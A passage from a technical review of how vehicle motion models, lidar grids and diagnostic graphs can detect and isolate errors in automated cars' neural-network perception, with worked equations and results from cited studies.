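The largest prediction error was 0.49 metres, so in a bend the error could exceed an offset of 30 centimetres, which matters a great deal to a car in a lane. An attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it and let the error grow slowly. Abdo and colleagues acknowledge that better prediction only slows such an attack, and they suggest an occasional position check from roadside equipment.

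All the detection figures are for conventional sensors. Abdo and colleagues also describe an attack that replays a chosen image to a ground vehicle's camera, but they do not report a separate detection rate or delay for it. The cars in CARLA used a neural network to find lanes, but the team did not report how well AVMON could check the network's output.

The correction could hide recurring errors in learned perception, because it treats whatever happened regularly in the training drives as normal. If a camera misjudged the lane at the same bridge on every drive, the correction network could learn to predict that error and remove it from the residual. The network's inputs also include sensor readings such as position, so a false reading may change the correction as well as the measurement. Abdo and colleagues note that the correction may also lose accuracy in conditions absent from the training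 data. In simulated wind and rain, however, it kept false alarms well below SAVIOR's.

### What the single-track model can support

At road speeds, a car does not go exactly where its wheels point, because tyres produce sideways force only when they slip a little. The single-track model, another name for the bicycle model, includes this effect. For small steering angles and constant forward speed v, it reads

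m (dv_y/dt + v ω) = F_f + F_r

I dω/dt = l_f F_f − l_r F_r

The first equation gives the sideways speed v_y of a car with mass m, and the second gives its yaw rate ω. I is the car's resistance to changes in rotation. F_f and F_r are the sideways forces at the front and rear axles, which lie at distances l_f and l_r from the centre of gravity. In the simplest tyre model, each force is proportional to the slip angle, the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the direction in which it moves:

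F_f = C_f (δ − (v_y + l_f ω)/v)

F_r = C_r (l_r ω − v_y)/v

C_f and C_r are the cornering stiffnesses of the front and rear tyres. When the driver steers by an angle δ, the front tyres slip first and push the nose sideways. As the car starts to rotate, the rear tyres slip too, and their force limits the rotation. The model can therefore predict the yaw rate and sideways speed from the steering angle and speed, without a gyroscope or camera.

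Van der Ploeg, Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fault Estimation With Structured Uncertainty*, used a linear vehicle model to estimate steering faults on a real car. They looked for two faults at once. One was a constant offset added to the steering angle, as from a slightly misaligned steering rack. The other was a loss of effectiveness, where the actuator delivers only part of the commanded angle. Both act through the front wheels, so their effects combine into one steering error:

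f = f_a + u f_m

where u is the commanded angle, f_a the offset and f_m the relative loss or gain. Suppose the rack is off by 0.1 degrees and the actuator delivers only 90 per cent of the command. At a command of 1 degree, the two faults cancel exactly. At 3 degrees, the wheels turn 0.2 degrees too little. Software can separate the faults only by comparing moments with different commands, and only if the faults stay nearly constant in between.

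The filter's first stage produces a residual that is unaffected by the unknown state and equals the combined steering error once a constant fault has settled. The second stage fits f_a and f_m to the residuals and commands from a recent time window. *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2020) showed in simulation that this approach can separate f_a from f_m. The 2025 version also allows for uncertain vehicle parameters, delays and measurement noise.

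The test car was a Renault Grand Scenic belonging to the Dutch research organisation TNO. Sheikhi and colleagues report that the filter estimated both faults within 0.15 seconds, much faster than a person would typically react. This result shows that a suitable model and ordinary vehicle measurements can quickly reveal a small discrepancy in how a real car moves. The experiment did not test perception, because the faults were in the steering. The model describes the effect of those faults closely, but there is no comparable equation for the effect of low sun on a lane estimate.

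The model also has to fit the current speed, as *Real-time Fault Estimation for a Class of Discrete-Time Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2021) showed in a simulation with a steering offset of 0.1 degrees. At 19 metres per second, this offset would move a car with a 2.7-metre wheelbase up to 12 centimetres sideways in the first second. The study compared a filter that adapts to speed with one designed only for 19 metres per second. The fixed filter's residual responded to the fault but did not settle at the fault's true size. Filters designed for 25 metres per second, like those from the PATH programme, would probably also need to adapt to speed on an ordinary road.

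### Where the model stops being valid

In the linear tyre model, doubling the slip angle doubles the force, but a real tyre's force saturates, or levels off, as it approaches the limit of its grip. In a hard turn, the linear model therefore overestimates the forces and predicts a tighter turn than the car can make.

Tyres have less grip on low-friction roads. According to earlier research cited in *Model Validity in Observers* (Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle, 2025), a kinematic model, which ignores tyre forces, is valid only up to a sideways acceleration of 0.5 μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration of gravity. This limit is about 4.9 metres per second squared on a dry road with μ near 1, but only 1.5 on packed snow with μ around 0.3. A car travelling at 25 metres per second reaches the lower limit in a bend with a radius of about 425 metres. Even if a camera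 detects the bend, the model's equations include no measurement of the snow's friction, so they cannot show that the limit is lower.

If a road slopes sideways by 5 per cent, the sideways accelerometer in a car driving straight ahead reads about 0.5 metres per second squared, although the car is not accelerating sideways. An observer that treats this reading as real acceleration adds about 0.5 metres per second to its estimate of sideways speed every second until another measurement corrects it. Simple single-track models do not include the slope.

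**Sideslip.** The lane model assumes that the car travels in the direction it points. A car like the Audi described below has a mass of 1,578 kilograms and rear tyres that together produce 100,000 newtons of sideways force per radian of slip. In a bend taken at 25 metres per second with a sideways acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared, it points about 0.02 radians further into the bend than it travels, so it has a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second. The lane model leaves out this speed, so its prediction would disagree with the camera even if the camera were right. A single-track model can predict most of this slip if its tyre model is right.

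### A healthy camera and a wrong model

Bou Ghosn and colleagues measured how wrong such predictions become on an Audi A6. They drove it in Braunschweig and on a test track, with accurate satellite and inertial equipment as the reference. They compared four models. Three were single-track models with different tyre formulas. The first used a linear formula; the second used the Dugoff formula, which lets the tyre force level off and needs only a few parameters; and the third used the more detailed Pacejka formula. The fourth model had four separate wheels and Pacejka tyres.

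The first comparison used 28 drives totalling about 45 minutes. At every sample, each model started from the true state and predicted the next 0.02 seconds. The errors rose clearly between a drive with a peak sideways acceleration of 4.1 metres per second squared and one with a peak of 4.9, so the boundary was placed at about 0.5 g. Older sources had put the limit for the linear tyre model at 0.4 g or even 0.2 g. The right limit depends on how much error an application can tolerate.

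In drives beyond the boundary, the linear model's average error in sideways speed rose from 0.020 to 0.038 metres per second, and the four-wheel model's rose from 0.012 to 0.018. Gaining an error of 0.038 metres per second in one step corresponds to an acceleration error of 1.9 metres per second squared, although noise in the reference may account for part of it.

Bou Ghosn and colleagues then built an extended Kalman filter around each model and ran it over whole drives. The filters received the car's ordinary measurements of acceleration, yaw rate, wheel speed and steering angle, but no camera data. They also trained a neural network to estimate the same quantities from the last 50 measurements, which cover one second of driving. The table shows the average error in sideways speed on drives kept for testing. The last column is calculated for the lane observer with a gain of 0.05 and 20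 frames per second. The calculation assumes that the observer uses the estimated sideways speed to predict the lane offset, and that the error in that speed keeps the same sign through a long, fast bend.

| Source of the sideways speed | Average error, peak below 0.5 g (m/s) | Average error, peak above 0.5 g (m/s) | False innovation above 0.5 g (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-track, linear tyres | 0.035 | 0.15 | 15 |
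| Single-track, Dugoff tyres | 0.022 | 0.14 | 14 |
| Single-track, Pacejka tyres | 0.022 | 0.12 | 12 |
| Four wheels, Pacejka tyres | 0.021 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Neural network | 0.016 | 0.06 | 6 |

With a linear tyre model, the innovation reaches about 10 centimetres in the first second and approaches 15 centimetres, the alarm threshold from the observer example, even though the camera's lane offset is correct. A monitor designed to treat every large innovation as a camera error would then reject a good measurement and leave the vehicle steering by a bad prediction, during a manoeuvre with little room for error. In gentle driving, the same model causes an innovation of only 3.5 centimetres.

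These averages may be optimistic because Bou Ghosn and colleagues calculated the filters' noise matrices separately for each drive, using the true errors, which a car on the road wouldn't know. The averages also include the calmer parts of each drive, so the error at the peak of a manoeuvre can be much larger.

A gain of 0.2 would keep the false innovation below 4 centimetres even with linear tyres, but the check would miss slow drifts. A better tyre model allows a lower gain with fewer false alarms, but above 0.5 g, switching from linear tyres to a four-wheel model with Pacejka tyres reduces the error in sideways speed by only a third.

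Part of the difficulty is that tyre parameters change with load, wear and road surface, while most models keep them fixed. *DynSSM* (Arrafi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses one neural network to adjust the parameters of a single-track model during the drive, within physically plausible limits, and a second to correct the remaining error. On data from a full-size autonomous racing car on a track not used for training, its next-step prediction error was up to 74 per cent lower for sideways speed and up to 89 per cent lower for yaw rate than that of the best earlier methods.

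Arrafi and colleagues designed their model for racing and did not test it with sensor faults. For a monitor, the limits on the model's parameters would probably be as useful as its accuracy. A correction that can take any value could make the model agree with a wrong lane estimate, even one in which the car jumps 40 centimetres sideways between two frames, which no plausible set of tyre parameters allows.

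## Can a motion model check what the network says about other road users?

A car can measure its own speed and yaw rate, but not another driver's steering or braking. These are unknown inputs to a motion model, as is a pedestrian's decision to turn back. The model can therefore give only a range of positions that the other road user could have reached, and an estimate outside this range points to an error. The check needs a limit on acceleration, because without one, some acceleration could explain any sequence of positions. For the same reason, an unknown input observer, which completely cancels the effect of unmeasured inputs, would leave nothing to test.

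### From a limit on acceleration to a range of positions

Suppose another car is at position p₀ and has velocity v₀. After t seconds its position is

p(t) = p₀ + v₀ t + ∫₀ᵗ (t − s) a(s) ds

The integral is the departure from constant velocity. If the acceleration a never exceeds a_max, the integral is largest when the driver accelerates or brakes at the limit the whole time, which gives

|p(t) − p₀ − v₀ t| ≤ ½ a_max t²

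The table uses an acceleration limit of 8 metres per second squared. Its last column shows how much the range widens if the estimated starting velocity is wrong by 1 metre per second.

| Time since the last estimate | Largest departure from constant velocity | Added by the velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4 cm | 10 cm |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 50 cm |
| 1 s | 4 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 2 m |

If the velocity comes from the previous two positions, the residual combines three successive positions with weights 1, −2 and 1. Its limit is a_max T², or 8 centimetres for steps of 0.1 seconds. Position estimates that scatter by 10 centimetres give this residual a standard deviation of 24 centimetres, so noise affects it more than braking does. A longer step helped in the lane model because the gyroscope measured the motion in between. There is no such measurement for other road users, and a step of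 half a second raises the limit to 2 metres. The check works best at short steps, where it mostly tests whether the track is smooth.

The limit of 8 metres per second squared is a compromise. *Predicted-occupancy grids for vehicle safety applications* (2025) assumes that other vehicles speed up at no more than 4.5 metres per second squared, brake at no more than 9 and accelerate sideways at no more than 7. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that a test car involved in a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. At 0.1 seconds, raising the limit from 8 to 9 widens the range by only half a centimetre, so a designer can set a generous limit. But a car that hits another one decelerates far harder than any of these limits allows, so the monitor would flag a correct estimate.

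Planners already calculate such ranges to keep clear of other vehicles. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) builds them up step by step:

R(i) = (A R(i−1) ⊕ B U) ∩ X

R is the set of states the other vehicle can reach, U is the set of its possible control inputs, and X is the set of admissible states, which excludes excessive speeds. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other. A monitor could use the same sets to check whether the network's next estimate is in R.

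### Jumps, impossible speeds and believable errors

If a network misplaces a car by 1 metre in a single frame, the first residual is 1 metre. The alarm threshold is 82 centimetres, which is three standard deviations of noise plus the 8 centimetres allowed for real acceleration, so the error would usually set off an alarm.

A limit on plausible speed catches other errors. *Comparing Monocular and Multi-View 3D Pedestrian Reconstruction Strategies for Urban Intersection Sensing* (2026) uses 12.4 metres per second, the fastest sprint on record, as the limit for people on foot. Tracks from the single-camera method had a realistic median speed of 1.3 metres per second, but some reached 40, partly because distance estimates for people far away were unsteady. The tracker also sometimes joined the tracks of two different people, in which case each position can be correct even though the speed is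 impossible.

An error in distance goes undetected if it grows slowly. If the error in the estimated distance to the car ahead grows with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it reaches 12.5 metres after five seconds but adds only 1 centimetre to each residual. In the lane model, an error was undetectable only if it looked like a motion with all known inputs at zero. Here, the sum of the error and the true motion only has to look like something a driver could do. Many more trajectories therefore count as healthy, and more errors go undetected.

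Errors proportional to distance usually fit a motion model too. If a camera network places everything 20 per cent too far away, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared seems to brake at 6. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) tested such errors in a simulated intersection, where an automated car had to find a gap in crossing traffic. Multiplying the distances of all crossing vehicles by a random factor between 0 and 2, fixed for each run, significantly reduced the smallest gap between vehicles. The estimated odds of a collision rose by 46 per cent, but the confidence interval included no effect.

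An object's motion is also weak evidence of its class unless the two clearly conflict. An object classified as a pedestrian but moving at 15 metres per second is suspicious, but a cyclist waiting at a red light moves like a pedestrian waiting there. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, describes PercepGuard, which uses a second neural network trained to predict an object's class from its sequence of bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects in the image. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the detector's class. It was designed to detect deliberate deception, such as a screen on the back of a car that makes the detector classify the car as a person.

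PercepGuard detected up to 99 per cent of attacks, but only 85.6 per cent when the attacker knew about the check and manipulated the shape of the boxes. Adding the observing car's speed and its speed relative to the object brought detection back to 99 per cent in simulation. In experiments with real screens and projectors, it detected 43 of 45 attacks. The false-positive rate of about 5 per cent is high for a street with dozens of objects. A learned check can also fail on unfamiliar scenes.

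### The observing car's own motion

Cameras and lidars measure positions relative to the car that carries them. As *MonoSOWA* (2025) points out, even parked cars therefore appear to move. To apply the acceleration limit, software first has to convert each measurement into fixed coordinates:

p = p_own + R(ψ) q

Here q is the object's position relative to the observing car, p_own is that car's position, and R(ψ) is a rotation by its heading ψ. Errors in p_own and ψ cause errors in p, and the effect of a heading error grows with distance. If the positioning software corrects the heading by 0.01 radians in one step, a car 50 metres away seems to jump half a metre sideways. A position jump like those of the WEpods shuttles would shift the computed positions of all objects at once.

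Steady errors are harder to notice. If a gyroscope reads 0.005 radians per second too high, a parked car 50 metres away appears to move sideways at 0.25 metres per second, which no acceleration limit would rule out.

Parked cars offer a stricter test, because their unknown inputs are zero and any apparent movement is an error. But the monitor must first establish that they are parked. *MonoSOWA*, a method for training detectors without human labels, compares a car's average displacement from frame to frame with the scatter of those displacements, and treats the car as stationary if the average is much smaller. A monitor that used this rule could mistake a slowly moving car for a parked one and report its real movement as a network error.

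### A lidar grid combined with motion history

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combined limits on motion with a direct check against lidar. The team, from Intel Labs, wanted a monitor that was simple enough for safety-certified processors and could find position errors of about 1 metre, which can put a car in the wrong lane, and speed errors of about 3 metres per second.

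The lidar part divides an area of 100 by 100 metres into square cells and marks those in which laser points from obstacles fall. Every object on the perception system's list should cover an occupied cell, and every occupied cell should belong to a listed object. The smallest position error that this check is certain to find is

√2 (c + δ) + γ ΔB

where c is the cell size, δ a safety margin and ΔB the uncertainty of the object's edges, multiplied by a chosen factor γ. With cells of 0.5 metres and a margin of 0.1, the first term alone is 0.85 metres. The check works better for objects reported too far away than for those reported too close. Lidar sees mainly the near edges of an object, and a box shifted towards the observing car may still cover them.

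The motion part compares two successive reports of the same object. It calculates acceleration and turn rate from the changes in speed and heading, then uses them to predict the second position from the first. It raises an alarm if the acceleration exceeds 7 metres per second squared, if the turn rate exceeds 90 degrees in 0.2 seconds, or if the predicted and reported positions differ by more than their error margins allow. The turn limit may suit pedestrians, but a car turning that fast at 10 metres per second would need a sideways acceleration of 8 g. A tighter limit for cars would be easy to add, but it would rely on the network's classification of the object.

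Buerkle and colleagues tested both parts in CARLA.

| Error added to the object list | Lidar grid | Motion history |
|---|---|---|
| Constant position offset | Reliable from 0.7 m, or 0.4 m with cells of 0.2 m | Not detected |
| Brief position error | Similar, but about 90% at an intersection where objects hid one another | Over 95% detected above 0.4 m when errors were rare |
| Brief speed error | Not detected | Detected above 2 m/s |
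| Constant speed error | Not detected | Reliable only above 6 m/s |

The motion check missed constant offsets for the same reason the lane residual does. It also became less effective when position errors occurred more often, because the errors then lasted several frames. A constant speed error shows only as a mismatch between the reported speed and the distance covered. An error of 3 metres per second produces a mismatch of 30 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is within the error margins. The monitor therefore missed its target for constant speed errors by a factor of two.

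The motion check's false alarm rate stayed below 5 in 1,000. If that rate applies to each object in each update, checking 30 objects ten times per second could still cause more than one false alarm per second.

In these tests, Buerkle and colleagues added errors to the simulator's true object list instead of using a neural network's output. The figures therefore show which sizes and durations of error the monitor can find, but not how often a real network makes them. With real lidar recordings from the nuScenes dataset, they again added errors to the true object positions, and the grid found about 90 per cent of large constant offsets.

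### Predicting the recording instead of the motion

A monitor can avoid the unknown inputs by using data from a single moment. In *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Hu (2020), working at General Motors, compared the output of the object detector Faster R-CNN with boxes calculated from a "world model", a digital description of the objects around the car. In a working system, this description could come from maps, roadside equipment and other vehicles. For each object, software converts its position into the observing car's coordinates, projects its corners into the camera image and draws the box that the detector should have found.

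For each expected object, Hu multiplies the overlap of the expected and detected boxes (their shared area divided by their combined area) by a score for how well the classes match. One minus the best result measures how badly the detector missed that object, and the average over all expected objects is the false-negative rate. In one frame the camera had five objects in view and the detector found one car, whose box overlapped the expected one by 73 per cent. The rate was therefore 1 − 0.73/5 = 0.85, which triggered the most severe alarm. The program also detected frozen images by checking whether successive frames were identical, blank images by their lack of variation, and delays by the processing time.

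The evaluation covered only 50 frames, and Hu created the world model by labelling the objects by hand, so it did not test whether a car could obtain such a reference on the road. In another frame the detector had a false-negative rate of 1 because it missed traffic signs, which were not among the classes it had learned. The result also depends on the car's own pose. A heading error of one degree shifts the expected box for a car 30 metres ahead by half a metre. If that car is 1.8 metres wide, the overlap falls to 55 per cent even for a perfect detector.

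More recent work replaces the external reference with a physical model of the sensor. In *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026) start from a network's estimate of another vehicle's position, size and heading. They calculate the radar echoes that such a vehicle should produce, accounting for which edges are visible, how strongly they reflect and how the spinning wheels change the signal's frequency. A poor match with the actual echoes indicates that the estimate is implausible, and the software then searches for a better-fitting heading. On 1,192 real radar frames, this improved heading accuracy by about 19 per cent.

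Unlike Buerkle's experiments, this test used a network's own errors. The method also needs no history, so it can reveal a constant heading error from the first frame. But the improvement measures how well the method corrects headings, not how often it would raise a false alarm.

Some perception software now applies motion rules itself. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) accepts a velocity only if the movements before and after a frame agree, and caps high speeds. This improves the output, but a later monitor that looks for impossible speeds cannot detect those the cap has removed. It would need the positions from before this processing.

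### An object that the network never reports

If the network never detects a pedestrian, the motion check can't calculate a residual because it has no estimate to compare with a prediction. In intersection simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, missed detections raised the odds of a collision about fivefold, more than any other error they tested. Their controller was deliberately simple and they tested only one type of intersection, but the result suggests that a check limited to reported objects misses a particularly dangerous error.

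An existing track can help reveal a missed detection, but only for a short time. If a car was 20 metres ahead a tenth of a second ago, it can't have vanished, so a missing detection is a discrepancy. After two seconds, the car could be up to 16 metres from its predicted position in either direction, and it may be hidden behind a lorry. The 2026 open-vocabulary system drops a track after a gap of more than two keyframes, which are half a second apart or less.

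In Tempe, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each change, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary. It detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. A motion check would have lost its history in the same way. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

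If an object has no track, another source has to report it. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, developed the lidar grid further for this purpose and left out the motion check. They tested it on real recordings with PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. At one confidence setting the network missed 90 of 3,046 relevant objects, and at a more sensitive setting it still missed a clearly visible cyclist. With the lidar grid as a monitor, only four objects remained undetected, all largely hidden behind others. False alarms rose from 9 to 62 at the first setting. But the network and the monitor used the same lidar, so both would miss an object that returns no laser points.

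In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) instead looked for signs of missed objects in the activations of the detector's intermediate layers. Their monitor examined short sequences of frames from nuScenes, about 15 per cent of which contained a miss. When set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, it also flagged 76 per cent of the frames without one. The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing at identifying frames with misses, probably because frames with more objects contain both more misses and more confident detections. So far, activations provide much weaker evidence of a miss than a second measurement of the scene.

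Running a second detector on every image takes a lot of computation. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) reduces this by adding hypothetical objects to the scene, checking whether they would change the planner's decision, and running a reference detector only on the parts of the image where they would. For places that no sensor can see, *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) assumes that a road user may be waiting at the edge of the visible area and calculates where that road user could go. This accounts for a child hidden behind a parked van, but not for a child in plain view whom the network has missed.

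## When a residual exceeds its threshold, which component is at fault?

A large residual shows that the quantities in an equation are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. The heading residual of the lane model combines the network's heading estimate, the gyroscope's yaw rate, the wheel speed and the curvature from the map. If it reaches −0.005 radians, the cause may be late images, gyroscope drift or an outdated map.

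Comparing each sensor with a combined estimate does not reliably show which sensor is at fault either. In *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026) combined lidar, satellite, inertial and wheel measurements on a racing car that reached about 256 kilometres per hour. The combined heading stayed within about 0.01 radians of the lidar odometry heading and within about 0.06 radians of the satellite heading. Lidar may have been more accurate, but the same pattern would appear if the software gave lidar more weight.

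### Fault signatures

The classical method uses several residuals, each insensitive to certain faults. Software compares the pattern of alarms with a table of signatures, the patterns that known faults produce.

The table below shows how four faults affect the lane model's offset and heading residuals and a distance residual, which is the distance travelled as measured by camera odometry minus the distance measured from the wheels. The car is travelling at 25 metres per second on an almost straight road. Each entry is the total over one second, without noise.

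| Fault | Offset residual | Heading residual | Distance residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: a knock turns it by one degree | −44 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Gyroscope: reads 0.005 radians per second too high | 0 | −0.005 rad | 0 |
| Map: shows a straight road where the real one bends left with a radius of 5,000 m | 0 | −0.005 rad | 0 |
| Wheel speed: reads 4 per cent too high | About 0 | About 0 | −1 m |

The knocked camera has a distinct signature, but the gyroscope and map faults share the same one, including the size of the residual. Yaw rate ω and curvature κ appear in the heading equation only as ω − vκ, so at constant speed v an error in one looks exactly like an error in the other.

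A fourth residual can separate the gyroscope fault from the map fault. This rotation residual is the turn estimated by camera odometry minus the turn measured by the gyroscope, so it does not use the map. The gyroscope fault changes both the heading and rotation residuals, while the map fault changes only the heading residual. However, late camera images also disturb both residuals whenever the car's yaw rate changes. Software has to use timing to tell late images from a gyroscope fault, because the effect of late images disappears once the car stops turning and the effect of the gyroscope bias remains.

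A camera odometry scale that is 4 per cent too small also produces a distance residual of −1 metre, so the monitor needs another measurement of speed before it can identify the wheels as the cause.

Thresholds also cause errors because the table reduces each residual to "alarm" or "no alarm". Suppose a small gyroscope fault pushes the heading residual over its threshold but leaves the rotation residual just below. The pattern now matches the map's signature, and the monitor identifies the wrong component. Sheikhi and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps the sizes of the residuals, treating them together as a point in space. Each fault has an assigned direction, and the method picks the fault whose direction is closest to the point. It has more difficulty when two faults occur at once, because their combined effect can point between their assigned directions.

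To design a residual that responds to one fault and ignores the others, an engineer can treat the other faults as unknown inputs. Varga's rank condition then becomes

rank [G_d G_other G_i] > rank [G_d G_other]

where G_i describes the effect of the fault of interest on the measurements, and G_other the effects of the faults to be ignored. For the gyroscope and map faults at constant speed, G_i is a multiple of G_other in the lane model, so the rank does not increase and no residual can separate them. Sheikhi and colleagues add that a separate residual for every fault requires at least as many outputs as faults. If there are too few, designers group several faults together and settle for identifying the group.

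### Banks of observers

A bank of observers can identify which sensor is faulty. Each observer uses the measurements of every sensor except one, and each leaves out a different sensor. A fault in the camera disturbs every observer that uses the camera, but the observer that leaves it out still predicts the other sensors' measurements correctly, which identifies the camera as the faulty sensor.

Suppose a car has three sources for its lane offset: the camera network, a satellite position with a map, and a lidar position with the same map. Three observers each use a different pair of these sources. If the camera's offset jumps by half a metre, the two observers that use the camera raise an alarm and the third does not, which identifies the camera as the faulty source. If the map instead shows the whole lane half a metre too far to one side, the satellite and lidar offsets are wrong by the same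 amount and still agree. The same two observers raise an alarm, so the fault is wrongly attributed to the camera. If two sensors fail at once in different ways, all three observers raise an alarm, and the pattern of alarms doesn't identify the cause.

With only two sources, the bank can detect a constant offset bias but cannot identify which source is biased. On the F-8, a model of the aircraft helped decide between paired sensors, but the lane model cannot resolve a constant offset because it is consistent with the car being in either position. A jump is easier to attribute if the software catches it when it happens, because the measurements from the source that jumped also violate the equations of motion.

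### Diagnostic graphs

A modern perception system has many more parts than the lane example, and most pass their results to other parts. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapts a method from the 1960s for finding faulty processors in a computer. The processors check one another's results. Healthy processors report correctly, but a faulty one's report may be right or wrong. With n processors, the method can identify at most (n − 1)/2 faulty ones with certainty, because a larger group of faulty processors could produce reports that make the healthy ones look faulty.

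Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed this into a method for perception software. A diagnostic graph connects each test to all the faults that could affect its result. Suppose one test compares the obstacles found by camera and lidar, and another compares the camera's obstacles with the combined list from the fusion software. If both tests fail, a camera fault alone can explain the result. Simultaneous faults in the lidar detector and the fusion software can also explain it, but that requires two faults instead of one.

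One of their algorithms searches for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results. Another uses a factor graph, a network of probabilities, to find the most probable set of faults. It learns from recordings how often each test misses a fault or fails when there is none, so it can treat a failed test as a false alarm. The team also trained graph neural networks to identify the faults directly.

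They tested the algorithms on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL driving simulator. The monitored components were a camera network, a lidar network, a radar detector and the fusion software. Three tests for each of the six possible pairs of outputs compared the number of obstacles, their positions and their classes, giving 18 tests in total. A position test failed if the two positions of an obstacle differed by at least 2.5 metres. The scenarios included an overturned lorry, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road.

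The table shows the results on 165 test samples. The first two columns of numbers show how accurately each method identified the faults, and the last column shows how accurately it detected that there was any fault.

| Method | Identification, all faults | Identification, modules only | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable faults (factor graph) | 93.3% | 83.0% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 83.2% | 89.1% |
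| Fixed ranking: suspect the less trusted source | 92.4% | 85.6% | 89.1% |
| Suspect everything in a failed test | 84.9% | 72.1% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was best at identifying faults overall, but it beat the fixed ranking by less than one percentage point. The ranking needs no training and assumes that radar is more reliable than fusion, fusion more than lidar, and lidar more than the camera. It was slightly better than the factor graph at identifying the faulty module. Antonante and colleagues attribute the strong results of such simple rules partly to the rules' tendency to report too many faults.

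The factor graph's accuracy also overstates its ability to find faults, because it includes the faults that the monitor correctly judged to be absent. Its precision was 85 per cent, so about one in seven reported faults was not real, and its recall was 67 per cent, so it missed a third of the real ones. It was worse at detecting faults than the simple methods because it sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. A car could therefore respond cautiously to any failed test and use the factor graph to look for the cause.

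In a separate scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The camera network missed it but the radar detected it, and the monitor correctly identified the camera as the faulty component 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 metres per second, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar networks both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped for a few metres, although the car was now closer to the deer. In ten runs at different times of day and in different weather, the monitor gave an average warning of 7.5 seconds and raised no false alarms.

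### How many faults a graph can identify

How many simultaneous faults a graph is certain to identify depends on how the tests behave when something is wrong. Antonante and colleagues calculated this number for the Apollo graph under three assumptions:

- If every test fails whenever at least one of its possible faults is present, the graph can identify up to five faults.
- If a test may pass when all of its possible faults are present, as when two networks make the same mistake, the limit is three.
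- If a test may pass when any of its faults is present, the limit is zero.

A faulty module and each kind of error in its output count separately toward these limits. A camera network that misses an obstacle counts as two faults. If the lidar network misses it as well, there are four, which exceeds a limit of three. Antonante and colleagues used the most cautious assumption in their own search for the smallest set of faults, and under that assumption there is no guarantee. The method can still be right in most cases, as the table shows.

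The 18 tests compare modules with one another, and an extended version also compares successive outputs after allowing for the movement of obstacles. None of the 18 compares an output with the vehicle's dynamics. Residuals from a vehicle model could be added as further tests, each connected to every component that appears in its equations. The 2021 paper suggests a similar test, which checks that successive satellite positions are no further apart than the vehicle could have travelled.

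Such residuals would add independent evidence, but not necessarily a guarantee. The offset and heading residuals each miss a constant bias in the quantity they check, so both are the weakest kind of test, for which the limit is zero. A designer could improve on this by listing a jump, a drift and a constant bias as separate faults and connecting each residual only to the faults it can reveal.

To measure how well any of these methods isolates faults, researchers need data in which the true cause is known. Apollo's faults came from a simulator that supplied the ground truth. The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues now offers 94 routines that add faults to camera, radar and lidar data at graded severity levels, and it labels every affected frame. Researchers could use it to compare isolation methods on the same faults, although a corrupted image does not always lead to a wrong estimate.

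### Moving in order to find the fault

It may be possible to tell apart two faults with the same signature when the vehicle moves differently. The gyroscope and map faults in the lane example each add −0.05 radians to the heading residual over ten seconds at 25 metres per second. If the car then drives at 20 metres per second for another ten seconds, the gyroscope fault again adds −0.05 radians, but the map fault adds only −0.04, because its effect is proportional to speed. If the network's heading estimates scatter independently by 0.001 radians, the difference of 0.01 radians is about four times the noise in the comparison. The comparison assumes that the gyroscope bias stays constant and the map error is the same along the whole 450 metres.

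Control engineers call this active diagnosis: software chooses the vehicle's inputs partly for the information they will produce. Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, measure how well a given series of inputs separates the true fault h from every alternative m:

λ = min over m of (1/N) Σ E[(ŷ_h − ŷ_m)ᵀ S_m⁻¹ (ŷ_h − ŷ_m)]

Here ŷ_h and ŷ_m are the measurements that a filter predicts under each hypothesis, S_m is the expected covariance of the innovation, and the sum covers N time steps. If λ is zero, at least one alternative predicts the same measurements as the true fault, and collecting more data with the same inputs will not distinguish them. This happens with the gyroscope and map faults at a constant 25 metres per second.

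The active method chooses inputs that increase the differences between the hypotheses' predictions. Kong and colleagues maximise the geometric mean of the distances between all pairs of hypotheses, because it is zero if any distance is zero, whereas an ordinary average could still be large. They tested the method on a simulated Mars satellite that could lose torque about one of three axes. With the normal attitude controller, identification failed in more than 45 per cent of trials, even with long records. With the active method, the failure rate fell quickly as the records grew longer, but the method did less well when the researchers halved the torque it could use.

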